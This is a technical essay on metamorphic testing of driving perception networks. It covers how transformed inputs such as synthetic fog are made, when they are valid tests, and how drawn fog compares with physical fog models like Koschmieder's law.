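# Realism and validity of transformed inputs in metamorphic testing of perception systems

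## How metamorphic testing is applied to perception systems

Metamorphic testing is a way of testing software when the right output for each input is unknown or impractical to determine. The tester runs the program on one input, changes that input in a known way, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. If the output changes when it should have stayed the same, the tester has reason to suspect a fault. The method dates from 1998 and began with ordinary programs, such as those that search an array or find the shortest path through a network. Researchers have since applied it to perception systems, which turn camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings or directly into a driving command. Most of this work tests self-driving cars.

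### What a perception system outputs, and what it costs to check

Most perception systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a large collection of examples, the training data. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), whose DeepTest was one of the first tools to test driving networks metamorphically, note that testers therefore have no hand-written logic to inspect, and that fully specifying correct behaviour would amount to recreating the logic of a human driver.

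The output takes several forms. Some networks map a camera image directly to a steering angle, which ranges up to 25 degrees to either side in the public Udacity driving data often used in this literature. An object detector returns boxes, each with a class such as car or person. A semantic segmentation network assigns every pixel a class such as road, sky or vehicle, and one common scheme has 19 classes.

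Checking any of these conventionally requires a label, the correct answer for the image, and people produce most labels. Steering labels are easy to collect because a car can log what its human driver did, but boxes take more work. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) estimates 7 seconds per box. At that speed, labeling the nearly 1.29 million boxes in the Berkeley DeepDrive training images would take about 2,500 hours, for which an inexpensive annotation service would charge about $46,000.

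Labelling individual pixels takes far longer. Annotators needed more than an hour and a half for each finely labelled image in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), which has no adverse weather. For fog, night, rain and snow, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) report 3.3 hours per image in *ACDC*. Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues (2024) report 4.6 hours per image in *MUSES*, a set of 2,500 images, most of them taken in similar conditions. Much of the extra time went on a second pass. Even people cannot make out parts of a foggy or dark image, so the ACDC annotators consulted a clear-weather picture of the same place before labelling those parts.

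Griffin and colleagues label the whole Berkeley set automatically for 29 cents of computing time, but their best automatic labels agree only moderately with the human ones on those driving images. Their F1 score is 0.499, where 1 would mean that the machine found every box the humans drew and added no others. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, tested a much newer model, SAM3, on 750 hand-labelled images. It averaged 56% on the standard detection score across bad weather and difficult light, which they judge insufficient for safety-critical driving. Weather does not fully explain the errors, since SAM3 scored just under 50% on the one well-lit campus route that served as a reference. Labels with this many errors can help train a detector, as they did in that study, but they are unreliable for checking whether another detector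 got a particular foggy image right.

A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem is the lack of a practical one. In steering, a given image also usually has no single correct angle, because a car can safely take slightly different lines down the same road, and no amount of labelling changes this.

### Source inputs, follow-up inputs and the relation between them

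Suppose a program for the sine function returns 0.8415 for an input of 1. Few people could say offhand whether that is right. But sin(−x) = −sin(x) for every x, so the program must return −0.8415 for an input of −1. If it returns −0.79, the tester knows it contains a fault without looking up the sine of 1.

The identity serves here as a metamorphic relation: a rule stating how a system's output must relate across two inputs, one of which is made from the other. The original input, 1, is the source input. The transformed input, −1, is the follow-up input. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *DeepRoad* (2018), use the same identity to introduce the general form

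$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)),$$

where *p* is the program as it ought to behave, *i* is the source input, $f_I$ is the change to the input and $f_O$ is the change that should follow in the output. For the sine identity both changes flip the sign. For the other familiar identity, sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), the input moves by a full turn and $f_O$ leaves the output as it was. Most of the driving relations are of this second sort.

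A program can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged satisfies sin(−x) = −sin(x) for every number but does not compute sine. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou et al., 2026) therefore defines a relation as a necessary condition of correctness. Under this definition, a relation may link more than two inputs, and the follow-up inputs may depend on both the source inputs and their outputs. The paper divides a test into four steps: choose the source inputs, construct the follow-up inputs, run the system on all of them, and check the relation.

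The idea of building new tests from old ones comes from Chen, Cheung and Yiu's *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). They objected that testers learned nothing more from a test once the program had passed it. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network of two-way links. Its answer is hard to check because the number of possible routes grows so quickly with the number of points. A formula in *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) gives nearly ten million routes between any two points in a fully connected network of twelve. But the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*, and a tester can check this by running the program once more.

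### Fog and the steering angle

For a driving network the corresponding rule is that fog must not change the steering angle by more than a tolerance. The road bends where it bends, whatever the weather. Write *D* for the network, *i* for a clear image and τ(*i*) for the same image with fog added. The relation is then

$$|D(\tau(i)) - D(i)| \le \varepsilon,$$

with ε as the tolerance. Say the network steers 3 degrees to the right on the clear image and 14 degrees to the right on the foggy one, and the tolerance is 10 degrees. The outputs differ by 11 degrees, so the pair violates the relation.

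If the correct angle, which the tester does not know, is the same for both images, the two errors must add up to at least 11 degrees, so at least one output is wrong by 5.5 degrees or more. The tester cannot tell from this which one. If the bend called for 13 degrees, the network did well in the fog and badly in the clear. Agreement between the outputs would not show that either is right, since outputs of 3 and 5 degrees on a bend that needs 20 would also satisfy the relation.

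The sine program needed no tolerance beyond rounding error. Steering does, and the choice is awkward. Tian and colleagues describe the trade-off: a very tight relation produces many false alarms, because small variations in steering are harmless, while a loose one lets real errors through. They tie the tolerance to the errors that the network makes anyway. Their relation is

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE}_{orig},$$

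where $\hat\theta_i$ is the human label for the original image, $\theta_{ti}$ is the network's output for the transformed image, $\mathrm{MSE}_{orig}$ is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ is a number that the tester picks. This version does use labels, but only for the source images. The follow-up image inherits the label of the image it came from.

For example, the paper reports an error of 0.06 for one network, Chauffeur. Steering angles are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the error is on that scale too, a λ of 5 allows the steering angle for a transformed image to differ from the label by almost 14 degrees before the tool reports anything.

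The number of faults a study reports therefore depends heavily on the tolerance the researchers chose, and readers can learn very little about a network from a count of violations without knowing that tolerance. For simple edits such as blurring, brightening and small rotations, the number of faults DeepTest reports across three networks falls from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10, with the tool's other setting held fixed. Liu and colleagues, who wrote 75 new relations for driving networks, found the same dependence. On Chauffeur, the average share of tests that counted as violations was 37.8% at a threshold of 0.01, 22.0% at 0.02, 7.3% at 0.05 and 0.4% at 0.2. They settled on 0.02 as a compromise. Zhang and colleagues instead report results at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, and the pair in the example above would count as a violation only at 10 degrees.

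Studies also differ over how much weather a relation covers. The relation in *DeepRoad* covers any weather, including heavy snow. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, mention in passing a more cautious version, in which a self-driving car should behave similarly on the same route under different non-extreme conditions. This version is closer to how engineers specify such systems, since a car has an operational design domain (the stated conditions in which it is meant to work).

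Many relations require the output to change. In one from *AutoMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the tester adds a red light to the view of a car approaching an intersection, and the car must slow down. Valle and colleagues move the object a robot arm has to pick up, and require the arm's path to shift by an amount between a lower and an upper multiple of the distance moved. The arm violates the relation if its path doesn't shift or shifts too far. Valle and colleagues also mention a relation for detectors, taken from medical imaging, in which the program must still find everything it found before after the tester extends the image with an independent region. The simplest relation for a segmentation network is that a change of weather leaves the class of each pixel unchanged. However, dense enough fog completely hides distant objects, and it is then unclear what the network should output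 for their pixels.

### Making the follow-up input

Turning a photograph of a sunny road into one of the same road in fog is much harder than changing 1 to −1, and testers have done it in four main ways.

The oldest method of transforming inputs is pixel editing, in which a program changes the stored image directly. DeepTest, for example, brightens or rotates the image, or adds a fog or rain effect.

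Generative models, which are neural networks that produce images, came next. *DeepRoad* uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce snow and rain. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. If training succeeds, the discriminator can hardly separate the generator's snowy roads from photographs of snowy roads. More recent tools, including *AutoMT*, use diffusion models. Engineers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real images and having a network learn to remove it. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a text instruction or an existing photograph. *AutoMT* uses one diffusion model to paint new objects into a chosen part of a driving image and another to apply instructions like "make it rainy" to the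 whole image.

With a simulator, the tester changes a virtual world and re-renders the camera's view, so the fog or extra car is part of the scene itself. Some researchers combine this with the previous approach. For example, *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) pairs a simulated counterpart of the real system with a generative model.

Reconstructed scenes fall between photographs and simulators. A neural network learns a three-dimensional model of a street from recordings of a real drive, and the tester can then insert a vehicle or move the camera and render the scene again.

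In all four, the transformed input may not be legitimate, whereas −1 is as legitimate an input to a sine program as 1 is, so a violation there is conclusive. Zheng and colleagues state as a general principle that violating a relation indicates a fault. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) says only that a fault is very likely, and this caution seems right for images. Tian and colleagues concede that their fog and rain pictures "may not be exactly reproducible in reality", because a real scene depends on many factors, including the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops. Zhang and colleagues criticize such images, arguing that when fog or rain looks wrong, it is difficult to determine whether the network or the testing technique is at fault.

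In the worked example, the network steered 3 degrees on a photograph and 14 degrees on an altered copy. If no camera on any road could have recorded that copy, it is unclear what the 11-degree difference shows about the car.

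## What makes a transformed input valid

In DeepRoad, the rule that weather must not change the steering has no exceptions. Zhang and colleagues write it as

$$\forall i \in \mathbb{I},\ \forall \tau \in \mathbb{T}:\quad D(\tau(i)) = D(i),$$

for every image *i* in a recorded drive and every transformation τ in the tester's set. The tolerance that they then allow loosens the demand on the outputs but puts no limit on the inputs. Zhang and colleagues do assume that their transformations leave the correct steering alone. However, nothing in the formula excludes a picture in which the image generator has painted over the road.

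### A relation with a condition

*Datamorphic Testing* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives relations the general form V ⇒ R, where *V* is a condition on the inputs, called the applicability condition, and *R* is the condition the outputs must then satisfy. Its example is again the sine function: if x + y = π, then sin(x) = sin(y). The relation does not apply to two numbers that do not add up to π.

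The steering rule in this form is

$$\tau(i) \in V \;\Rightarrow\; |D(\tau(i)) - D(i)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where *V* is the set of images for which the relation specifies what the network should do. A follow-up image is valid if it lies in *V*. (The source image has to lie there too, but it is normally a photograph from a real drive and seldom causes trouble.) If the follow-up image lies outside *V*, the implication is true whatever the network returns. The pair is then uninformative, and the tester should count it neither as a pass nor as a failure.

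If a relation leaves out a necessary condition on its inputs, a correct program can violate it, even in simple arithmetic. *Bug or not Bug?* tests a toy calculator with a relation that requires the sum of two numbers to increase when both are multiplied by a constant greater than 1. On random pairs of digits from 0 to 9, 1% of the tests violated the relation, because 0 + 0 stays at 0 whatever the constant. The calculator adds correctly, but the relation needs the condition that the digits are not both zero.

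An image of 900 by 256 pixels contains 691,200 numbers, and nobody knows how to write "this shows a foggy road" as a condition on them. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) therefore states conditions in words. One of its requirements is that the driving network shall not accelerate if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane. The paper notes that "in the same lane" can take many forms in pixels, since lane lines may be solid, dashed or worn, and the road may curve or reflect the light.

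They took this requirement from a Virginia law against following too closely. They made the condition stricter than the law and the required response milder (the car need not brake), so that any violation of the requirement also breaks the law. This is a sensible way to write metamorphic relations too, but it is easy to get wrong. Ten metres is shorter than a two-second gap only above 18 km/h, and a driver pulling away in a queue properly accelerates with the next car much less than ten metres ahead.

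In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human performance to limit how far an image may be transformed. They argue that a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the system's either. They measure the change in the image rather than the transformation's setting, because brightening a dark image helps the viewer while brightening a bright one hides things. Their scale runs from 0, for a change that is invisible or an improvement, to 1. Experiments with about 2,000 people showed how far each of eight transformations could go before people's performance suffered.

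For artificial frost, the limit was 0.84 if the requirement is that a system's accuracy should not fall, and 0.91 if it is only that the system's answers should stay the same. A frosted picture at 0.88 is therefore valid for one requirement and invalid for the other, so whether a picture is valid depends on the requirement.

### Programs that reject bad inputs, and networks that do not

Ordinary programs typically check preconditions, and an input is valid if it satisfies them. A square root function, for example, is supposed to raise an error when it receives a negative number. Riccio and Tonella (2022) use this example in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* to explain why validity is a harder problem for neural networks. Precondition checks save testers a lot of work. In one test of a geometric mean function, reported in *Exploring a Test Data-Driven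 Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (2023), 59% of the inputs satisfied the metamorphic relation and none violated it. The other 41% crashed the program, so the testers could recognise them as invalid without judging what they meant.

A neural network computes an output from any array of numbers with the right dimensions, so it gives no indication that an input is invalid. For example, an animal classifier that receives a photograph of a car returns the name of an animal.

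Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, describe the difference in terms of structure. Ordinary code first tests whether the input is valid, then runs either its main logic or its error handling. A typical network has no separate part for the test and no output that means "error". What its developers hope for is also conditional:

$$\Pr\big(N(i) = S(i) \mid i \in V\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

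The network *N* should agree with the specification *S* on valid inputs, except for a small error rate δ. The formula does not cover invalid inputs, and the network won't reject them, so the tester has to.

### From a violation to a defect

A tester who reports a defect on the strength of a violated relation relies on four premises:

1. A correct system satisfies the relation for every follow-up image in *V*.
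2. This follow-up image is in *V*.
3. The correct output for this image is the one that the relation assumes (here, the same steering angle as before).
4. The two outputs differ by more than the tolerance, and the tolerance is wide enough to allow for harmless differences.

If all four premises are true, at least one of the two outputs is wrong. The third premise follows from the first two, but stating it is useful because testers usually judge validity from the follow-up image alone, and a picture of a snowy bend doesn't show whether the bend was equally sharp before the snow.

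A metamorphic relation can itself be wrong. One that required a car to keep the same speed in fog would wrongly fail every system that sensibly slows down. In the toy calculator, adding the same nonzero constant to both inputs leaves their difference unchanged but changes their sum. When a relation fails on every test, the researchers assume that it does not apply to the function. That is safe for addition, where the reason is obvious, but it would be rash for a driving network, which may fail on every foggy image because it drives badly in fog.

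If instead the rule is sound but the image lies outside its domain, the tester reports a failure on a task the system was never required to perform. For example, if fog is so thick that the whole image is an even grey, no steering angle is correct, so an 11-degree change is not an error.

When a transformation changes the correct output, the test can report correct behavior as a fault. For example, a generator that adds snow may also redraw the edge of the road and make the bend sharper. A network that then steers further is correct but fails the test. The test can also miss a defect, since a network that keeps the old angle is wrong but passes. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish these two harms for simulators. False alarms send engineers after faults that exist only in the simulation,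 and false confidence leaves real failures undiscovered. Studies that count only violations can reveal false alarms at best.

The tolerance causes false alarms if it is too tight. Repeated runs of the same simulator test can also give different outcomes, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call flakiness. A tester who has run the clear-weather version only once cannot tell whether a difference in steering in the foggy version is due to the fog or to chance.

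### Five properties that people call validity

Most of the disagreement is over the premise that the image is in *V*, because researchers use different tests for it. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) combines several requirements: a valid input must belong to the input domain, have a meaning that people can recognise, and still look natural after the change. An image can have some of these properties and lack others, so they need separate definitions.

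Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the system's input domain. A photograph of a car is therefore invalid for an animal classifier. The definition requires only that the input be recognisable, so a valid input may have a different label from its source image, or may be a picture that no camera could have taken.

An image is realistic to the extent that it resembles what the real sensor would record. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish realism from fidelity, which is how accurately a model represents selected properties of the thing it models. A fog program could reduce contrast with distance exactly as real fog does and still produce images that don't look like photographs.

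A transformation from one image to another preserves the label if the correct output for the second image is the one expected under the metamorphic relation.

For Dola and colleagues, a valid input is one that is in-distribution, meaning likely under the distribution from which the training data came. Their reason is that a network learns from examples and can only be expected to generalise to inputs like them. They train a second network on the same data to estimate how likely an image is, and reject images below a threshold. *VeriFlow* (2024) turns the idea into a formal precondition,

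$$\{x : p(x) \ge t\},$$

where *p* is the estimated density of the data and *t* is a threshold, chosen for instance so that the set holds only the most typical 1% of examples. The attraction of such a condition is clear from an experiment with handwritten digits in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). A program that searched all possible images for ones that broke a rule about the classifier often came back with random noise. When the search had to stay close to the data, its counterexamples made much more sense.

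An image can be close to the data and still be unrecognisable to people. *TestifAI* (2026) includes altered images that score equally on a standard measure of distance from the unaltered data, but only some of them are identifiable.

Finally, an image may show road, light and weather conditions within the system's operational design domain (ODD). Whether it does depends on a specification, not on the training data or human eyesight, and specifications can be unclear. Zhu and colleagues say, for example, that adding glasses to a face is not a meaningful test for automated passport control, because travellers have to take their glasses off. A few pages later, they list a traveller with glasses among the abnormal conditions that testers of the same system should cover. Both views are defensible, but until the designers decide whether the gate should recognise such a traveller or prompt them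 to remove the glasses, there is no correct output to test against.

### Hard cases

The following table applies the five properties to cases on which they disagree.

| Follow-up input | Recognisable | Realistic | Label-preserving | In-distribution | Inside the ODD or other stated domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreal picture of a dog | yes | no | yes | probably not | only if the system must handle edited pictures |
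| Convincing house number with a different digit | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Real snow, after training only in sunshine | yes | yes | yes, if the road is visible | no | depends on the specification |
| View through a dirty or cracked lens | depends on the damage | yes | depends on the damage | rarely | only if the specification covers camera faults |
| Adversarial perturbation | yes | to the eye | yes | depends on the detector | only if it covers attacks |

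Riccio and Tonella note that people may still recognise a digitally modified dog as an animal even if it looks extremely unrealistic. Such an image is valid under their definition. In a later paper, however, *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) write that cartoon-like images with an identifiable object are "arguably not valid test inputs". They ask human judges about the label and about realism separately.

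The system's requirement can determine whether an unreal image is a valid input. Mozumder and colleagues require a classifier to give the label of some kind of bird if "the single real animal" in the picture has feathers, wings, a beak and two legs, and they chose the quoted words to exclude paintings. Under a requirement like this, a picture of an unreal dog is outside the domain even if people easily recognise the dog, though it would be a valid input for a program that sorts a family's pictures, including cartoons.

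Riccio and Tonella used several tools to alter house-number pictures of the digit 5 until a classifier no longer read them as a 5. One tool mostly produced pictures that looked like real house numbers but showed another digit, in one instance a 1. A classifier that labels that picture a 1 is right, but the tool records a misclassification. Neither a person nor a program can catch this error by checking the follow-up image alone, because it looks like a real house number and the change of digit shows only in comparison with the original.

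A transformed input can be valid even if it falls outside the distribution of the training data. Mozumder and colleagues come close to denying this when they write that realistic inputs lie on that distribution. But a photograph of a snowy street is realistic even if the system was trained only on sunny scenes. If the manufacturer says that the car can drive in snow and it steers off the road, that is a defect, even if the lack of snow in the training data explains it. Otherwise a manufacturer could shrink the set of valid tests by collecting less data. If the operational design domain (ODD) excludes snow, the same photograph is not a valid test of the steering.

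The in-distribution view is still useful. Dola and colleagues observe that a low density means the network had too few examples of that kind to learn from, which is useful for a developer to know about a failure. The in-distribution view is also a reasonable stand-in for *V* when there is no specification, as with the digit classifiers they tested, but a car on public roads should have a specification.

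Zhu and colleagues count dust on the lens among the abnormal operating conditions of a passport gate, so for them it belongs in the tests. Hu and colleagues likewise chose their transformations using a checklist of computer vision hazards that includes camera faults such as poor focus. An image taken through a dirty lens is as real as any other, but the metamorphic relation applied to it may be wrong. A car should steer as before when there is a little dust on the lens, but if a crack runs across half the view, it should perhaps warn the driver and stop. The better system would then fail a relation that requires the same steering.

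The purpose of the test also matters. Riccio and Tonella mention a tool that adds small patches of random pixels or blacked-out squares to images, and note that such corruptions are hard to observe in the real world unless the camera malfunctions. A blacked-out square is therefore a poor way to test driving in bad weather, though it may be a good way to test driving with a broken camera.

An adversarial perturbation is a tiny, usually unnoticeable change to an image's pixels, computed to make the network fail. The perturbed image is valid by Riccio and Tonella's definition because people still recognise it and its correct label stays the same. It also looks realistic, although a camera would practically never record that exact pattern by chance. Riccio and Tonella conclude that tools that generate such perturbations are more relevant to testing security than to testing whether a system does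 its ordinary job. This seems right, so the specification has to say whether the system must withstand attackers.

### What invalid inputs can still show

One objection to requiring realistic images is that unrealistic ones can also reveal faults. If blending a grey pattern into an image changes the steering angle by 11 degrees, the network is fragile, whether or not a camera could have taken that image. Nobody has a complete list of what cameras will record over millions of kilometres, so an image that seems impossible may still occur. Attackers also use unrealistic images.

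Showing that a network is unstable takes different evidence from showing that a car steers wrongly in fog. Weissl and colleagues write that traditional adversarial attacks mainly assess robustness and not functional behaviour. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that robustness, or stability under changes, does not by itself establish any correspondence with reality. An unstable response to an impossible picture is therefore evidence of failure on a real road only if networks with the first problem tend to have the second. That may well hold for some transformations, but it has to be tested on real images.

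A security test must also restrict its inputs to images that an attacker could get into the system. An attacker who controls the camera's data stream can use any image, while one who can only put stickers on road signs has far fewer options. A perturbation that requires exact control over every pixel is therefore a valid test only against the first attacker.

Even the claim that a network is fragile is weak if the input has no correct output. Given a completely white image, the network has to return some steering angle, and no angle is more correct than another. The designers may want the system to reject such an image instead. Ordinary software testing includes negative tests, which feed a program erroneous or unusual data to check how it handles them. If engineers add a detector for unusable images to a driving system, the white image becomes a valid test of that detector, with rejection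 as the required output.

Without such a detector, invalid images mostly waste developers' time. Dola and colleagues point out that developers have to examine failed tests to decide which ones matter, and may stop using a tool if too many of its reports concern meaningless images.

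## Fog and rain drawn on images compared with physical models of weather

Whether a foggy image is a valid test depends a good deal on how the fog was added. Tian and colleagues made the fog and rain for DeepTest by stacking several Adobe Photoshop filters, and they cite two online photography tutorials, one on adding dramatic rain and the other on creating mist in landscapes. They class both effects, like blurring, as convolutions, which compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixel and its neighbours. Such a filter has no information about which pixels show the road just ahead and which show a hill two kilometres away.

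To Zhang and colleagues, DeepTest's foggy picture looked like a dimmed original mixed with a scrambled "smoke" effect, and the rainy one like the original with a group of lines on top. They objected that the density of real fog varies with depth, and that real rain usually wets the camera or the windscreen and so blurs the view. (Strictly, an even fog is equally dense everywhere, and what grows with distance is the amount of fog the camera looks through. The objection stands either way.)

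At a λ of 5, DeepTest reported 4,448 violations for drawn fog and 741 for drawn rain, compared with 330 for all the simple edits combined. One network, Rambo, accounted for 4,112 of the fog violations. Rambo's input is the differences between three consecutive frames, and a fog layer that fades every frame also shrinks those differences, which may partly explain the high count.

For simple edits, DeepTest ignores any transformation that moves the network's mean squared error too far from its error on the original images, because an edit such as a large rotation may change the correct steering angle. Tian and colleagues exempted fog and rain from this check because they should not change the correct angle. The limit used for the figure of 330 was 0.03. In a separate experiment, fog raised the error of another network, Epoch, from 0.10 to 0.18, so the check would have excluded the fog at that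 limit. The exemption makes sense if the fog is realistic, since a network that drives badly in real fog will show such a rise in error, but the tool has no other automatic check that would catch unrealistic fog.

### The standard fog equation

Fog droplets do two things to the light on its way from a car to the camera behind it. They scatter some of it out of the line of sight, and they scatter daylight from all around into it. Suppose that every metre of fog removes a fraction β of the light *L* heading for the camera and adds the same fraction of a constant glow *A*, the airlight. Then

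$$\frac{dL}{dx} = -\beta L + \beta A.$$

If the light leaves the car with brightness *J* and travels a distance *d*, the solution is

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}.$$

In the standard model of fog, often called Koschmieder's law, the observed pixel *I* is a mixture of the clear-weather pixel *J* and the airlight, and the transmission *t* is the share of the light from the car that reaches the camera. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used this model to make Foggy Cityscapes, a set of 20,550 street photographs with added fog.

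For two surfaces at the same distance, such as a dark car and the road beside it, the airlight cancels out of the difference:

$$I_1 - I_2 = (J_1 - J_2)\,t.$$

So *t* is also the share of the contrast that survives. Visibility, *V*, is the distance at which 5% of it is left. Setting $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 20}{V} \approx \frac{3.0}{V}.$$

Meteorologists speak of fog only when visibility is below one kilometre, which means a β of at least 0.003 per metre.

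In fog with a visibility of 100 m, β is about 0.03, so a car 20 m ahead keeps $e^{-0.6}$, or about 55%, of its contrast, and a car 80 m ahead keeps $e^{-2.4}$, or about 9%. If the car has a brightness of 50, the road 110 and the airlight 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the car and road differ by 60 levels in clear air. In the fog, their values are about 118 and 151 at 20 m, a difference of 33, and about 186 and 192 at 80 m, a difference of 5 or 6. An overlay that mixes every pixel half and half with a grey of 200 gives 125 and 155, a difference of 30, at both distances.

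| Distance | Contrast left in fog with 100 m visibility | Contrast left under a 50% overlay | Visibility at which real fog would leave 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 86% | 50% | 22 m |
| 20 m | 55% | 50% | 86 m |
| 40 m | 30% | 50% | 173 m |
| 80 m | 9% | 50% | 346 m |

The overlay matches this fog only at a distance of about 23 m. It shows the road surface as if through extremely thick fog and the background as if through fairly light fog, which cannot happen in uniform fog. For a network that estimates a bend from the far end of the road, the overlay is an easier test than real fog and can hide a defect. For a network that uses the lane markings just in front of the car, it is a harder test and can produce a false alarm.

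Flat fog remained in use after DeepTest. Kirillova, Mirza and colleagues (2024) note in *Into the Fog* that some widely used collections of image corruptions still contain "non-realistic planar fog simulations". They use the equation instead, and their four outdoor severity levels correspond to visibilities of less than 100, 50, 20 and 10 m. A severity in metres is more practical than a level from 1 to 4 because a tester can compare it with the conditions in which the manufacturer says the car will work.

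The equation also changes each pixel's colour without moving the pixel, so the edge of the road stays in place. The correct steering angle therefore stays the same as long as the road remains visible.

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) labels vehicles up to 100 m away in a simulated city and uses the same labels for the clear version of each scene and for three densities of fog. In the densest fog, visibility is 50 m. A car at 100 m then keeps $e^{-6}$, or 0.25%, of its contrast, and the 60-level difference in brightness between car and road shrinks to 0.15 of a level, which will normally vanish when the program rounds to whole numbers. No detector could then find the car in the camera image, but it is still labelled. A relation that requires the same boxes in clear air and in fog therefore needs a limit on distance as well as on visibility.

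### Where the distances come from

The equation needs a distance for every pixel, which a photograph does not record. For Foggy Cityscapes, Sakaridis and colleagues started from pairs of pictures taken side by side, which a program can use to work out depth. The resulting depth map had large holes and severe errors, so they cut each picture into roughly 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a plane to every patch that had enough reliable depth values. They gave each remaining patch the plane of another patch close to it in colour and position.

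Adding fog to photographs using estimated depth works imperfectly at the outlines of objects, where the depth may jump, for example, from a car at 15 m to a building at 60 m. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) uses the boundaries between classes of object to keep these edges cleaner. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) avoids the problem by adding fog to computer-generated streets, whose depth is exact. It reports far more realistic pictures than those in Foggy Cityscapes, although the streets are artificial.

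Most newer tools use a neural network to estimate depth from a single photograph. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, compared such a network with one that fills the gaps between measurements from lidar, which measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. On a standard set of driving scenes, the root-mean-square error was 1.9 m for the lidar-based network and 3.9 m for the photograph-based one. They chose the photograph-based network anyway because the lidar-based one placed the sky 40 to 50 m away. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, a sky placed at 45 m would keep about a quarter of its original colour, so blue would show through above a street hidden by fog.

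Only the product βd enters the equation, so an error in distance has the same effect as an error in visibility. The photograph-based network's distances were off by 15% on average. If it overestimates every distance by 15%, a tester who asks for 100 m of visibility gets 87 m, which is tolerable. If it overestimates some distances by 15% and underestimates others by 15%, cars at 80 m keep between 6% and 13% of their contrast instead of 9%.

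Kirillova and colleagues use a network that estimates only relative distances, and they warn that without known reference points in the scene, the stated visibility may not match the real one. Estimating depth separately for every frame also makes the fog flicker in video. Depth errors along a car's outline can leave a clear rim around it in thick fog, which a detector might well use to find the car. For a tester, this rim is probably worse than an incorrect visibility distance, because real fog never produces one.

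### Airlight, and a test in a fog chamber

The equation assumes a single airlight for the whole image. Sakaridis and colleagues say this generally holds only by day. At night, street lamps and headlights each light up the fog around them.

Many programs that add fog to clear daytime photographs take the airlight from the sky in the photograph, which makes the fog too blue. Air molecules scatter blue light more than red, but fog droplets are large enough to scatter all visible colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang measured more than 2,000 real daytime fog pictures from two collections and found almost equal amounts of red, green and blue in both. They therefore make the airlight a neutral grey and keep its brightness within the range they measured, about 64% to 86% of the maximum.

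Real fog can also be patchy. Kirillova and colleagues imitate this by multiplying the depth by a random cloud-like texture, which they hold fixed throughout a video so that the fog does not shimmer.

*SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaces the standard equation with a simulation of light. It treats fog as a volume in a virtual scene and traces many random light paths through it, including light that bounces off the road or comes from several lamps. A simulated camera then turns the light into an image with lens blur and sensor noise. The noise matters because it becomes more noticeable as fog gets denser, whereas the standard equation fades it along with everything else in the clear photograph.

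They checked the result against real fog, which is rare in this literature. They built a glass chamber 1.5 m long and half a metre wide and high, lined it with black cloth and placed four light bars on each side of the front. An ultrasonic atomiser produced the mist and two fans spread it evenly. To measure density, they sent a laser beam through the chamber and compared its power with and without fog:

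$$\beta = \frac{\ln(P_0/P_u)}{u},$$

where $P_0$ is the power in clear air and $P_u$ the power after a distance *u* in fog. This is the formula for *t* solved for β, so it gives exactly the number that a fog program needs.

Xie and colleagues used a mobile phone to photograph a standard card with 24 colour patches in a chamber. They filled the chamber with fog until the card disappeared, then took a picture and a laser reading every second as the fog cleared. They also built a virtual copy of the chamber, matched its lights, card and camera to the real ones in clear air, and rendered the card at each measured fog density. As the fog thickened, the red, green and blue values in their simulation followed the same trend as in the real pictures, while those from the standard equation did not.

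This is good evidence for the simulation in the conditions tested, although it rests on similar curves rather than a stated error. Those conditions also favored the simulation. The equation assumes even daylight, and a dark box with lamps at one end is close to the worst case for it, so its failure there is little evidence of how it would perform on an open road on a grey morning. The small size of the box is less of a concern because transmission depends only on density times distance, even though hiding a card within 1.5 m takes fog about a hundred times as dense as the densest in the SynFog pictures.

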